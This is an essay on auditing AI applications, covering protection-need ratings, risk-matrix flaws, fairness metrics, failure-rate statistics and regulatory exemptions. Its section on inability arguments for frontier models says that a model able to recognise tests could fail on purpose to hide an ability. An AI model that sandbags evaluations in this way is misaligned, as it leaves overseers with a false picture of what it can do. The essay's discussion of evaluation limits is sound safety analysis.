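Many developers now build applications on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained by another company, and they usually can't inspect how it was trained or on what data. According to *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Fraunhofer's 2024 white paper, the requirements still depend on what the application is for, not on the technology behind it. The credit lender's fairness risk is rated high whether the bank trained a small model itself or rents access to a large one.

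The white paper compares this with code generation. If a foundation model writes part of a program, the programmers have no reason to drop their usual tests, because those tests show whether the program does its job. Similarly, the bank has to test its lending software on loan applications, even if the underlying model performs well elsewhere.

A foundation model makes it harder to establish the facts behind a rating. Suppose the factory adds a chat window, based on a large language model, where technicians can ask about a warning. A technician might ask whether a named colleague's shifts have more breakdowns. The system would then be processing data about people, and its answer could influence how a manager treats that colleague, so the low rating for fairness could no longer be relied on. The developer also may not know whether the training data included personal or licensed material that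 the model could reproduce, which makes it harder to rule out a high rating for data protection.

The range of possible inputs is another problem. Carmakers describe the conditions in which an automated vehicle has to work, and can then search this "operational design domain" systematically for weak points. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* describes doing the same for a foundation model as a whole as practically impossible. Developers instead compare models on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks. Benchmarks can help the bank choose a model, but they can't measure how badly a wrong answer would harm an applicant.

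For the same reason, it makes little sense to give the foundation model a single protection requirement. The same model could write birthday poems or recommend medical treatments, so there is no single worst case to rate. Developers can rate the finished applications they build with the model, but they need its provider to answer questions about how it was made. According to the white paper, providers are likely to do so only under pressure from regulators or customers. The paper describes the applications as the greater concern, because they are so quick to build that developers may skip quality assurance.

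### MISSION KI gives the ratings a pass mark

A newer German standard attaches more consequences to the difference between a medium and a high rating. The government-funded initiative MISSION KI published this voluntary quality standard in November 2025 for AI systems below the EU AI Act's high-risk threshold. Fraunhofer IAIS helped develop it with the consultancy PwC Germany and several testing and standards organisations, including VDE, according to VDE's press release *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). The standard could apply to the factory's software but not to the bank's, because the Act classes creditworthiness assessment as high-risk.

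The assessor again begins by rating protection needs as low, moderate or high, and must always examine reliability. The standard then breaks each dimension down into criteria, indicators and "observables", which the assessor can grade from A to D. According to the OECD's *MISSION KI* page, part of a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, a criterion with a high protection need must get an A overall, while lower needs require lower grades. The result is a pass or a fail, but the standard doesn't quantify the residual risk.

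This makes the consequences of a rating clearer than in the Fraunhofer catalog. It also gives companies a reason to rate their systems too low, because a lower rating makes the test easier to pass. External validation is optional. VDE offers to help with the assessment, and its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes a workshop in which VDE consultants and the customer prepare the protection needs analysis together. The workshop should help an inexperienced company understand the categories, but it isn't an independent check on the rating.

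There is little public evidence of how the standard works in practice. In *Trusted AI as a Location Advantage* (2025), an interview published by the German internet industry association eco, MISSION KI's deputy project manager Simon Boffen said the team was testing the standard in real applications. He gave no results, and the OECD page lists no use cases.

Germany's TÜV organisations, which inspect and certify products, have piloted a separate certification programme for AI. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, reports that a software company, the Baden-Württemberg police and a care project called CoPilot Pflege took part in the pilot. The organisations plan to finalise the test criteria using what they learned and start the programme in 2027.

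### What grids lose

Many organisations, including the Australian government, combine likelihood and severity in a grid. Louis Anthony Cox analysed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

For example, a grid might divide the yearly likelihood of a harm at 10% and 50%, and the damage at €100,000 and €1 million. Each scale has three steps, and the middle cell means medium risk. A harm with a 12% likelihood and damage of €120,000 belongs in that cell, with an expected loss of €14,400 a year. So does a harm with a 48% likelihood and damage of €960,000, although its expected loss is €460,800 a year, 32 times as much.

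A grid can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose this one rates likely harms with moderate damage as high risk, and unlikely harms with severe damage as medium risk. A harm with a 60% likelihood and damage of €150,000 is then rated high, with an expected loss of €90,000. A harm with a 9% likelihood and damage of €5 million is rated medium, although its expected loss is €450,000. An auditor who began with the high-rated risks would examine the smaller expected loss first.

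Cox showed that the order can even be wrong throughout. In one example, likelihood and damage both run from 0 to 1, and the grid divides each scale at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. The two values are assumed to always add up to 0.75, so worse harms are less likely. A risk with values of 0.4 and 0.35 is then rated low, with an expected damage of 0.14, while a risk with values of 0.65 and 0.1 is rated medium, with an expected damage of 0.065. Every low risk has a higher expected damage than every medium one, so an organisation would do better setting its priorities at random than by using the grid. The assumption is artificial, but serious harms are often rarer than mild ones.

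These comparisons treat expected loss as the correct measure of risk. An organisation may reasonably worry more about one disaster than about many small losses with the same total, and a grid can reflect that if its designers choose the cells accordingly. The designers must still decide how much more the disaster matters, and a coarse grid makes that decision easy to avoid.

The Fraunhofer protection requirement doesn't combine likelihood with damage, so it can't produce this kind of reversal, but it still loses a lot of information. For example, a system that wrongly refuses one visa in ten gets the same high rating for fairness as one that wrongly refuses one in 10,000. This does little harm when the rating only determines where to look, because both systems deserve a close examination. But using the rating to decide which system to fix first would be a serious mistake.

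### Do different assessors agree?

A rating is also less useful if it depends on who made it. Raters using the Fraunhofer tables could easily disagree about, for example, when an influence is "strong" or a financial loss is "medium". The clearest evidence on how much such judgements vary comes from other fields.

In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (2013), David Ball and John Watt studied how people use risk grids to rate the hazards of public leisure activities, including travel. They report that assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and that ratings still varied widely after participants had had plenty of time to think and learn. Ball and Watt attribute much of the variation to differences in people's beliefs and worldviews, which better instructions alone are unlikely to remove.

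Software security is closer to AI auditing. Security specialists rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a severity score from their answers to a fixed set of questions. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) and found that they answered some of the questions differently from one another, even for common types of flaw. When 59 participants later rated the same flaws again, 68% of them changed their severity ratings.

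Assessors may agree with each other more often when using the Fraunhofer tables, since there are only three ratings and most rows include examples. Automated credit lending is listed in the high row for fairness, so two assessors are unlikely to disagree about it. They will find it harder to agree on systems that resemble none of the examples, which is where they most need the tables.

The catalog's requirement for a written justification helps here, because a second assessor can see which assumption led to a rating and challenge it. But someone who reads a plausible justification first may just accept it. Having two people rate each dimension separately and then compare their ratings would be a better test, and it takes little time with only six dimensions.

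## When may a dimension be skipped, and what if that is a mistake?

Under the Fraunhofer catalog, an assessor who rates a dimension as low risk can skip the rest of its examination but must explain the rating in detail, with reference to the rating table. Reliability always gets at least a medium rating, so an audit can skip at most five of the six dimensions.

Poretschkin and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that a dimension with a low rating contains no significant risks, so skipping it saves work and fits the audit to the system. This is hard to dispute when the dimension is fairness and the system predicts machine failures from vibration readings.

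If an assessor rates fairness as low risk and skips it, nobody has to list the groups that the system might disadvantage, decide what fair treatment would mean, check the training data for bias, or test whether the finished model treats groups differently. Nobody summarises the remaining fairness risks either, because only dimensions with a medium or high rating get a summary. The audit may then contain nothing about fairness except the explanation of the low rating, which the assessor can write before anyone has tested anything.

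### What a wrong skip costs

If an assessor rates a harmless dimension as medium, the team examines it, finds little, and learns that the rating was too cautious, but when a dangerous dimension is rated low, nobody runs the tests that would have exposed the mistake. Rating a high-risk dimension as medium is less serious than rating it low, because the assessor still examines the same risk areas as for a high rating.

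Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose it costs €20,000 to examine a system's fairness. If the system treats a group unfairly and nobody notices, the damage is €2 million, including the losses of the people affected. The examination finds 80% of such faults in time, and fixing them costs almost nothing. The expected costs are then:

| | Fairness examined | Fairness skipped |
|---|---|---|
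| No chance of a fault | €20,000 | €0 |
| 10% chance of a fault | €60,000 | €200,000 |

The €60,000 consists of €20,000 for the examination and €40,000 for the faults it misses (10% × 20% × €2 million). Examining the harmless system therefore wastes €20,000, while skipping the risky one costs an extra €140,000, or seven times as much.

Examining the dimension prevents an average loss of *p* × 80% × €2 million, where *p* is the chance of a fault. Skipping it is therefore cheaper only if *p* is below 1.25%, or one in 80.

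The same calculation supports the catalog's rule when the worst possible damage is low. If it were €20,000, the examination would prevent an average loss of at most €16,000, even if a fault were certain. The assessor could then skip the dimension without knowing how likely a fault is, which is a good reason to base the rating on damage alone. But this works only if the assessor has estimated the damage correctly.

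### The advertising example

An assessor could misjudge the damage from personalised advertising, which the catalog lists as low for fairness. Suppose the assessor has to rate the software that chooses which advertisements each member of a social network sees, and simply cites the catalog's example.

The Facebook study by Ali and colleagues shows how large the skew can be. They bought advertisements for several kinds of jobs, specifying the same target audience for each. The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Those for supermarket cashier jobs reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for jobs at taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black.

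These differences arose in Facebook's delivery system, which predicts who will find an advertisement relevant. In another experiment, the researchers made the pictures in their advertisements almost transparent, so people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. The audiences were still skewed, which suggests Facebook's software was analysing the pictures to choose viewers.

Complaints are unlikely to expose this kind of fault. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a lumber job doesn't know she missed it, and the employer may believe it went to everyone.

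In June 2022, the US Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over housing advertisements and settled the case at the same time. The department alleged that Meta's software used characteristics such as race and sex to select who saw the ads. Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and to stop offering a tool that looked for people similar to an advertiser's existing audience.

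Meta also had to build a system to narrow the gap between the people who were eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who saw it. The two sides later agreed on targets. Under one of them, the gap measured by sex had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the advertisements covered by the end of 2023. An assessor who had rated fairness as medium would have had to set a criterion like this before any lawsuit.

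The English edition of the catalog, published seven months after the settlement, still listed personalised advertising in the low row. An assessor who followed the definition in that row would have avoided the mistake, because a social network's member profiles usually reveal age and gender, and people who never hear about a flat can't apply for it.

In defence of the example, most advertisements are for things like shoes, where a skewed audience does little harm. But a social network can use the same software to advertise flats, where the harm can be greater. The possible damage therefore depends on what advertisers choose to promote, so the developer can't promise it will stay low unless the network refuses some kinds of advertisement.

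### Who gains from a low rating?

The developer often writes the documentation, including the ratings, and usually pays for the extra work that a medium rating brings. Other people may suffer most of the damage if the rating is too low. Suppose the developer in the calculation above would bear only a tenth of the €2 million. With a 10% chance of a fault, the €20,000 examination would save the developer €16,000 on average. Skipping it would therefore leave the developer €4,000 better off on average, but would leave the developer and the people affected €140,000 worse off in total.

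Even an honest team could do this, because the fairness table contains vague terms, such as "sensitive" output and "significant" impact, which a team with a deadline may interpret in its own favour.

A developer can also get a lower rating by defining the system narrowly. For example, a hiring tool might consist of one program that extracts qualifications from CVs and another that ranks the applicants. The first program looks harmless by itself, but if it often fails to recognise foreign degrees, the second will rank the people who hold them too low.

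Someone other than the developer should therefore approve a low rating. In Australia, an official must do this before a government agency can stop after the short assessment. External auditors could also check a few low-rated dimensions at random. Developers wouldn't know which ones the auditors would choose, so they would have more reason to rate all of them honestly.

### What else disappears with a skipped dimension

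A fault in one dimension may show up only in the tests for another. Suppose a warehouse robot uses a camera to stop when a person is in its way. An assessor might rate the fairness risk as low because the robot makes no decisions about anybody. But suppose the camera detects 99% of workers with light skin, who make up 90% of the staff, and only 59% of those with dark skin. It then detects 95% of all workers. A reliability test that reported only this average would hide the danger, while a fairness test would compare the two groups.

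Skipping transparency can do even wider damage because one of its four risk areas is auditability, which covers whether the developer has documented and checked how the system was built and how it runs. If the assessor skips this, there may be no records to explain a later failure in reliability or security.

Skipping a dimension also makes the final weighing of dimensions against each other less informative. For example, an advertising company might delete data on its members' gender and ethnic origin to protect their privacy, which would make it harder to measure whether its advertisements reach men and women equally. An assessor who had skipped fairness might miss this conflict and record the deletion as a pure improvement.

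A low rating may be correct at first but become wrong when people start using the system differently. Five of the six dimensions have a risk area for such changes, called "control of dynamics". For fairness, it covers changes in outside conditions and in how users behave. An assessor who skips fairness also skips this area, including the monitoring that could show that the low rating is out of date.

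A more specific justification would help. The assessor could write that an advertising system's rating is low only while the system delivers no advertisements for housing, jobs or credit, rather than that the system has little effect on people. Anyone who knew the company had started accepting such advertisements could then see that the rating no longer applied.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

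The EU AI Act has a similar exit, but with more outside control. Article 6(3) lets a provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, exempt a system from the high-risk rules even though its use is listed in Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains the conditions as they stand after the July 2026 amendments. The system must meet at least one of them:

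- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a human has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A provider can never use the exemption for a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal aspects such as their likely performance at work.

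The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the conditions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but software that scores or ranks them probably does not. Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is preparatory work, but recommending a decision on the case goes beyond that. A provider can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement. A hiring tool that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job would be high-risk in any case, because it profiles them.

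The Commission also stops providers from gaining an exemption by defining a system too narrowly. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the provider has to classify them as one system, so the CV program in the earlier example could not get an exemption while it was feeding the ranking.

The Act and the catalog can lead to different results because Article 6(3) depends on a system's task, while the catalog's rating depends on possible damage. In one of the European Commission's examples, software that scans visa files, converts them to text and sorts them into fixed folders could be exempt as long as it doesn't evaluate or hide anything. The catalog would not allow the software's fairness risk to be rated low, because passports reveal people's age and gender. A fairness examination might then find that the software misreads names from some countries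 more often than others. The Commission accepts that an exempt system may still carry some risk, and doesn't require a separate assessment of that risk.

A wrong exemption also removes more than a wrong low rating in the catalog, because none of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems then apply. The provider must therefore write an assessment before putting the system on the market. It must cover the system's purpose, why the system falls under Annex III and which condition applies, and show that the system does no profiling. Authorities can ask for this document, reclassify the system and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules.

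The provider must also register the exempt system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed abolishing this duty, but the European Parliament and the Council restored it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing. In the final regulation, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but shortens the form, so providers no longer have to summarize their reasons for claiming the exemption. A company that wants to buy the system can look up which condition the provider relied on, but has to ask the provider why it applies.

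### A reason for every exclusion

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, is a standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. Its Annex A lists 38 controls. An organisation can leave out those it doesn't need, and it records these choices in a document called the Statement of Applicability.

According to SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide from a compliance software company, this document must list every control and give a reason for including or excluding it. A control that is critical for a lender's credit models may be unnecessary for a team that uses AI only to search internal documents. If an organisation excludes a control without a credible reason, the auditor reports the exclusion as a finding.

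The organisation makes these exclusions after assessing its risks, whereas an assessor using the catalog skips a dimension before the detailed risk analysis. The organisation must also go through the complete list, so it is less likely to overlook a control it needs.

The catalog could borrow this idea by requiring a reason for each risk area instead of one for the whole dimension. To skip fairness, the assessor would have to explain separately why the system is unlikely to treat people unfairly now and why this is unlikely to change. That would take a few more minutes and make the assessor less likely to overlook future changes.

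The Statement of Applicability is only a partial solution because it concerns an organisation's controls. A company could adopt all 38 and still fail to notice that one of its systems disadvantages women. Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* explains that organisations can use the standard purely internally, so outside scrutiny isn't guaranteed either.

### When a model is too weak to be dangerous

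Developers of the most capable AI models sometimes use an inability argument, which holds that a model needs no safeguards against a particular harm because it is too weak to cause that harm. For example, a developer might release a model without safeguards against helping novices make biological weapons, arguing that the model fails at steps they would need help with.

This is better supported than a low rating in the catalog, because the developer has to test the model first. But the tests have to establish an upper bound on what the model can do. Failing a task that is easier than the harmful one is evidence of inability, provided the testers tried hard to help the model succeed. If the model passes every task, the testers learn only that its limit is higher than those tasks. Even when the model fails, the developer needs a margin of safety, because better methods may later get it to do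 more.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. To get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, METR gave it 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some in research and development. Mythos 5 solved several that no public model METR had tested before could solve, but it sometimes misunderstood detailed instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Even with these weaknesses, METR could not establish an upper bound with these tasks and said it would need to develop additional hard ones.

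METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the weaknesses it had seen and partly on the model's capabilities, which seemed to follow the existing trend. A small amount of extra information from Anthropic supported this conclusion. METR added that a more confident judgement would require more time, tests and information from the developer.

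That conclusion was reasonable, but it is a weak basis for doing without safeguards. A trend can roughly predict how capable the next model will be, but it can't rule out a model well above the trend. The extra evidence also came from the company whose model METR was testing. Inability arguments are even weaker when models can recognise tests, because a model could then fail on purpose to hide an ability.

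When tests can't establish an upper bound on the model's capability, the developer should assume, as OpenAI sometimes has, that the model may be capable of the harm, and put the safeguards in place. The developer may end up paying for unnecessary safeguards, but if the harm would be catastrophic, that is a less serious mistake than leaving out safeguards that were needed.

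## How do developers show what their mitigations achieve?

When a dimension's risk is rated medium or high, the developer has to show that its mitigations work. In the Fraunhofer catalog's top-down phase, the developer turns a general concern into a criterion that the system could fail. In the bottom-up phase, the developer gathers evidence that the system meets the criterion. For example, the automated credit lender has a high risk rating for fairness, but a bank could mean many different things by "fair".

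### From a worry to a target

The developer first lists the groups that the lender might put at a disadvantage. Poretschkin and colleagues start with the characteristics named in Germany's General Equal Treatment Act: nationality or ethnic origin, gender, religion or ideology, disability, age and sexual identity. The developer considers each one and adds any other group that the product might harm. For a lender, this could be people who recently moved to the country and have no credit history there.

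Next, the developer writes down which differences in treatment are acceptable. A lender can't treat everyone alike, because it has to turn down people who can't afford the loan. In the catalog's insurance example, charging by age may be appropriate because age can affect what a customer costs the insurer, but charging men and women different premiums for car insurance is undesirable. The developer also has to show that the differences it accepts are lawful.

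This leads to an objective, for example that women have the same chance of getting a loan as men in a comparable financial position. To measure this, the developer could sort applicants into bands by income and debt, and calculate the gap in approval rates within each band:

*D* = | P(approved | woman, band) − P(approved | man, band) |

The first term is the share of women in the band whom the lender approves, and the second is the share of men in the band whom it approves. The catalog lists the underlying definition of fairness as "conditional statistical parity". The target interval could be 0 to 0.03 in every band, so the two approval rates may differ by at most three percentage points.

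This criterion depends heavily on the bands. If women in the region earn less than men, the lender will approve fewer women overall and can still meet the criterion perfectly. Someone who thinks unfair wages shouldn't affect lending would compare overall approval rates instead. A third option, "equal opportunity", compares approval rates only among people who would repay, but the lender never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid. The developer has to explain how it deals with such conflicts between definitions.

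The catalog calls for a second criterion, with its own target, for bias in the training data. A developer who decides not to examine the data has to say why.

### Measures in four places

Reweighing, one possible measure, gives some past decisions more influence on the model than others. Suppose loan officers approved 40% of the 4,000 past applications from women in one band and 60% of the 6,000 from men. The approval rate for the whole band was 52%. At that rate, the officers would have approved 2,080 women instead of 1,600, so each approved woman gets a weight of 2,080 ÷ 1,600 = 1.3. By the same calculation, each rejected woman gets 0.8, each approved man about 0.87 and each rejected man 1.2. In the weighted data, both groups have an approval rate of 52%.

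The finished model may still treat the groups differently. It could, for instance, learn to reject part-time workers, more of whom are women. The rest of the bank's software can also undo the correction. The developer therefore needs measures in several places:

| Place | Measure for the credit lender | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check past decisions for bias and reweigh them | Documentation |
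| AI component | Measure the gap on applications the model never saw in training, and adjust the model if the gap is too wide | Documentation and test report |
| Surrounding software | Test the complete application, including fixed rules such as "reject anyone with under a year in their job" | Documentation and test report |
| Operation | Recalculate the gap every month | Documentation, process description and test report |

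Each kind of evidence has its own requirements. Documentation must make clear to a competent outsider why the mitigation works. A test report must describe the test data and set-up as well as the results. A process description must set out the planned steps in detail, even if the system isn't running yet.

Developers don't have to take every measure in the catalog, and Poretschkin and colleagues say doing so would usually be neither feasible nor proportionate. The chosen measures only have to be sufficient together. The fairness chapter, though, requires developers to justify leaving out corrections to the data or to the model's results.

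Because the catalog sorts measures by risk, an engineer who wants to know everything it recommends for the training data has to look through all six dimensions. In *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) call the catalog the most comprehensive guideline they know of, but potentially cumbersome. They propose four "cards" that follow the order of the work: use case, data, model and operation. That order is easier for the engineer, but the catalog is better for an auditor who wants to know whether the lender is fair, because the relevant evidence is in one chapter.

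### The overall assessment of a risk area

After putting the measures in place, the developer writes an overall assessment of the risk area, explaining how far the measures, tests and planned processes achieve the objectives and recording any criterion that the system misses. The developer builds the safeguarding argument from these assessments. For the lender, the argument is that women and men in a comparable position have the same chance of a loan, because tests on unseen applications show that the gap is within the target in every band. The verdict on the dimension as a whole comes later.

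The last step in that argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose the developer tests the lender on 1,000 women and 1,000 men from one band, and it approves 71% of the women and 73% of the men. The two-point gap is within the three-point limit, so the lender passes. But with samples this small, the 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from about −2 to +6 points, so the lender could slightly favour women or miss the target by a wide margin. To rule out a gap above three points with the same confidence, the developer would need to find the same two-point gap among about 15,500 applicants of each sex in that band alone, and a small bank may never have that many.

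The catalog's fairness chapter calls for the measured values but not for a margin of error. An assessor should ask for one anyway.

The other fairness risk area, control of dynamics, has its own criteria and overall assessment. The lending system may become unfair if the bank retrains it on new decisions that are biased. The standard of fairness may also change, for example if a new law forbids a distinction that used to be acceptable. The developer has to decide how often to repeat the measurements, who watches for changes in the law, and what happens when someone finds a problem.

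Before launch, all of this is only planned, so Poretschkin and colleagues allow a system to get a positive result if its planned monitoring would be sufficient. They add that an assessment during operation should check whether the bank carries out the monitoring and whether it works. A customer who sees a positive result should therefore ask when the assessment took place.

### The price of having no universal thresholds

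The catalog sets no general thresholds, so a bank could propose a gap of ten points instead of three if it could justify the figure.

Because developers set their own targets, two banks can both pass although one tolerates a gap three times as large as the other's, so a customer can't compare them by their results. The assessor also has to argue about the target in every audit, usually with a developer who knows the product better. A developer can even run the tests first and then find reasons for a target just above the result. The catalog puts criteria before measures to prevent this, but a developer who writes the documentation at the end can easily reverse the order. A simple remedy would be for the developer to give the assessor dated criteria before the tests.

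Fixed thresholds have problems of their own. One example is the set of minimum BLEU scores for machine translation, which are 35 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters. The scale in *Toward Improving Health Literacy in Patient Education Materials* (2022) rates translations scoring 30 to 40 as "understandable to good" and those scoring 40 to 50 as high quality. It seems sensible to require the higher grade for medical letters.

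But the same BLEU score can mean different things for different languages or collections of text. *Using Deep Learning to Generate Semantically Correct Hindi Captions* (2026) strongly advises against comparing scores across them, and notes that the score depends heavily on how the software splits the text into words before scoring it. A threshold of 45 for translating letters from German into English may therefore be too strict or too lax for translating letters from German into Turkish.

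A system can also reach a high score without doing its job. *Benchmarking Automated Clinical Language Simplification* (2020) deals with software that rewrites clinical notes in plain language. In one example, copying the original sentence gives a BLEU score of 0.85, or 85 on the scale used above, although the patient would understand no more than before. BLEU has a similar weakness in translation because it counts matching words. If a translated letter leaves out the "not" in "do not take with alcohol", its score drops very little.

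Poretschkin and colleagues recommend using as many performance metrics as possible, so that developers don't optimise a system for just one. These can include human ratings. For *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of language models in medicine, experts compared machine translations with the English originals and rated accuracy, fluency and completeness separately, each on a five-point scale. An assessor could require top marks for the accuracy of medical letters but accept lower marks for their fluency.

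### What 300 tests without a failure prove

Some criteria set a maximum failure rate. Suppose the bank is worried about harmful errors, by which it means rejecting people who clearly meet its own lending rules. The developer picks 300 applications at random, experts check the lender's decisions, and they find no such error. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 300 decisions without an error is

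(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

For *p* = 1%, this is 0.049, so a lender with that failure rate would pass the test about once in 20 attempts, and one with a higher rate would pass less often. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

If no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000. One failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

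This calculation holds only under several assumptions:

- The tests resemble real use. A random sample of last year's applications says little about the applicants of a new branch abroad, and nothing about people who deliberately try to trick the system.
- The tests are independent. If the sample contains many near-copies of the same application, the developer has in effect run far fewer than 300 tests.
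- The experts notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 2%.
- The system stays the same. After an update, the old result no longer counts for much.
- The developer reports every attempt. A lender with a failure rate of 1% has a 63% chance of passing at least once if the developer draws 20 fresh samples.

A developer who finds an error, fixes it and repeats the same 300 tests violates the first assumption, because those tests have now shaped the system.

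The limit also applies only to applicants as a whole. If 30 of the 300 applications came from people over 70, the test shows only that the failure rate for this group is below about 10%. A developer who wants to claim the same limit for every group needs about 300 tests for each.

Even across all applicants, a 1% error rate can do a lot of harm. A bank that decides on 100,000 applications a year could make 1,000 harmful errors and still pass a smaller test of 100 applications more than a third of the time.

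### Two safeguards that miss the same errors

Suppose the lender does make 1,000 harmful errors a year, and the bank adds two safeguards. An employee reviews every rejection and catches 90% of the errors. A software filter compares every rejection with similar applications and catches 80%. The number of errors that get past both depends on whether they miss the same ones:

| Overlap | Errors that remain |
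|---|---|
| The filter catches everything the employee misses | 0 |
| Their misses are independent | 20 |
| The filter catches half of what the employee misses | 50 |
| The filter catches nothing that the employee misses | 100 |

The figure of 20 comes from multiplying 1,000 by the two miss rates, 10% and 20%. This is correct only if the errors that the employee misses are no harder for the filter to catch than other errors. In the last row, the filter catches none of the errors that the employee misses, although it still catches 80% of all errors when the developer tests it alone.

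In practice, some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 errors are obvious and 200 are subtle. The employee catches 98% of the obvious ones and 58% of the subtle ones, or 900 in total. The filter catches 95% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones, or 800 in total. Even if their misses are independent within each type, about one obvious error (800 × 2% × 5%) and 67 subtle ones (200 × 42% × 80%) get past both. These 68 errors are more than three times the 20 expected from multiplying the overall miss rates, although both overall success rates are unchanged.

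The developer can only find out how many errors get past both the filter and the employee by testing the two together. One way is to plant known errors among ordinary cases and count how many get through. The planted errors must be as subtle as real ones, or the safeguards will look more effective than they are. The employee should also know about the filter during the test, because people may check less carefully when they think software will catch their mistakes.

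### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government instead uses a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which a department must complete before it uses an automated system to make or support decisions about people. The current version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, it may deduct 15% from its risk score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four impact levels the system gets, with boundaries at about 25%, 50% and 75%.

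PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* covers an AI assistant that helps staff at Canada's public works department clear a backlog of pay cases. The assistant looks up rules, compares them with an employee's record and recommends what to do, and a member of staff decides. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, which had the same deduction but maximums of 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. The assistant scored 54 for risk and 38 for mitigation. Because 38 is 83% of 46, the department could deduct 15% from the risk score, which reduced it to about 46, or 37% of the maximum. That is Level II. Without the deduction the score would have been 43%, also Level II, so the mitigations didn't change which rules applied.

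Anyone can check this calculation, because departments have to publish their results. The catalog has no comparable calculation, since every safeguarding argument has its own criteria. But the 15% is the same whether a department's mitigations prevent nearly all errors or hardly any, because departments earn points for things like consulting people, keeping audit trails and having a process to check the data. Consultation alone is worth up to 10 of the 77 points.

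The points for risk can be just as inaccurate. The public works department's risk score rose by two points because it reported a "moderate impact" on health and well-being, but the impact it described was a benefit. The assistant would relieve staff of dull work and reduce their stress. The department reported little to no impact on the economic interests of individuals and wrote about savings and better service, without discussing how a wrong recommendation could affect somebody's pay. Departments that don't know the answer to a question have to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it makes a system look safer when the department knows less about it. Australian officials have to do the opposite when they are unsure.

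The sharp cut-off at 80% also causes problems. Canada's immigration department (IRCC, 2023) reported a risk score of 52 and a mitigation score of 35 for one of its systems. The mitigation score was only three points lower than in the payroll case, but the system got no deduction.

Under the current version, a single mitigation point can change a system's level. A system with 90 risk points and 61 mitigation points gets no deduction, so its score stays at 53%, which is Level III. With 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. The level helps determine how much humans must be involved. Before the government amended it in June 2025, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision at Level III, but let systems at Level II decide without direct human involvement.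 Under those rules, a department could have earned the missing point by consulting one more group, and then removed the person who made the final decision and could catch the system's mistakes.

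## When is the remaining risk acceptable, and who decides?

Under the Fraunhofer catalog, the assessor examines all of a dimension's risk areas and then judges the remaining risks to be negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. Poretschkin and colleagues say this judgment should reflect the dimension's protection requirement, so a gap that is negligible when the requirement is medium may be too large when it is high.

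The assessor then looks across the dimensions and decides whether the whole application is trustworthy:

- If the remaining risks are unacceptable in any dimension rated medium or high, the application is not trustworthy.
- If they are negligible in every such dimension, it is trustworthy.
- If some are non-negligible but none is unacceptable, the application can count as trustworthy only if the developer plausibly shows that all of them are unavoidable, because reducing them would conflict with an objective in another dimension.

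The last rule makes "acceptable" a misleading label. Suppose a bank could close a small fairness gap by hiring two more people to review rejections, but decides that this costs too much. Money is not one of the six dimensions, so the expense doesn't count as a trade-off that could excuse the gap, and the application fails even though the assessor called the gap acceptable. This strictness gives developers a good reason to argue that their gaps are negligible. The catalog doesn't define "negligible", so the developer's criteria should also state how large a gap can be and still count as negligible.

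### A trade-off between fairness and accuracy

Credit scoring is the catalog's main example of conflicting objectives. Leaving out personal characteristics protects applicants' data but can make predictions worse. A model that experts can interpret may be less reliable than one they can't. Letting staff intervene gives humans more control but can make the system easier to manipulate.

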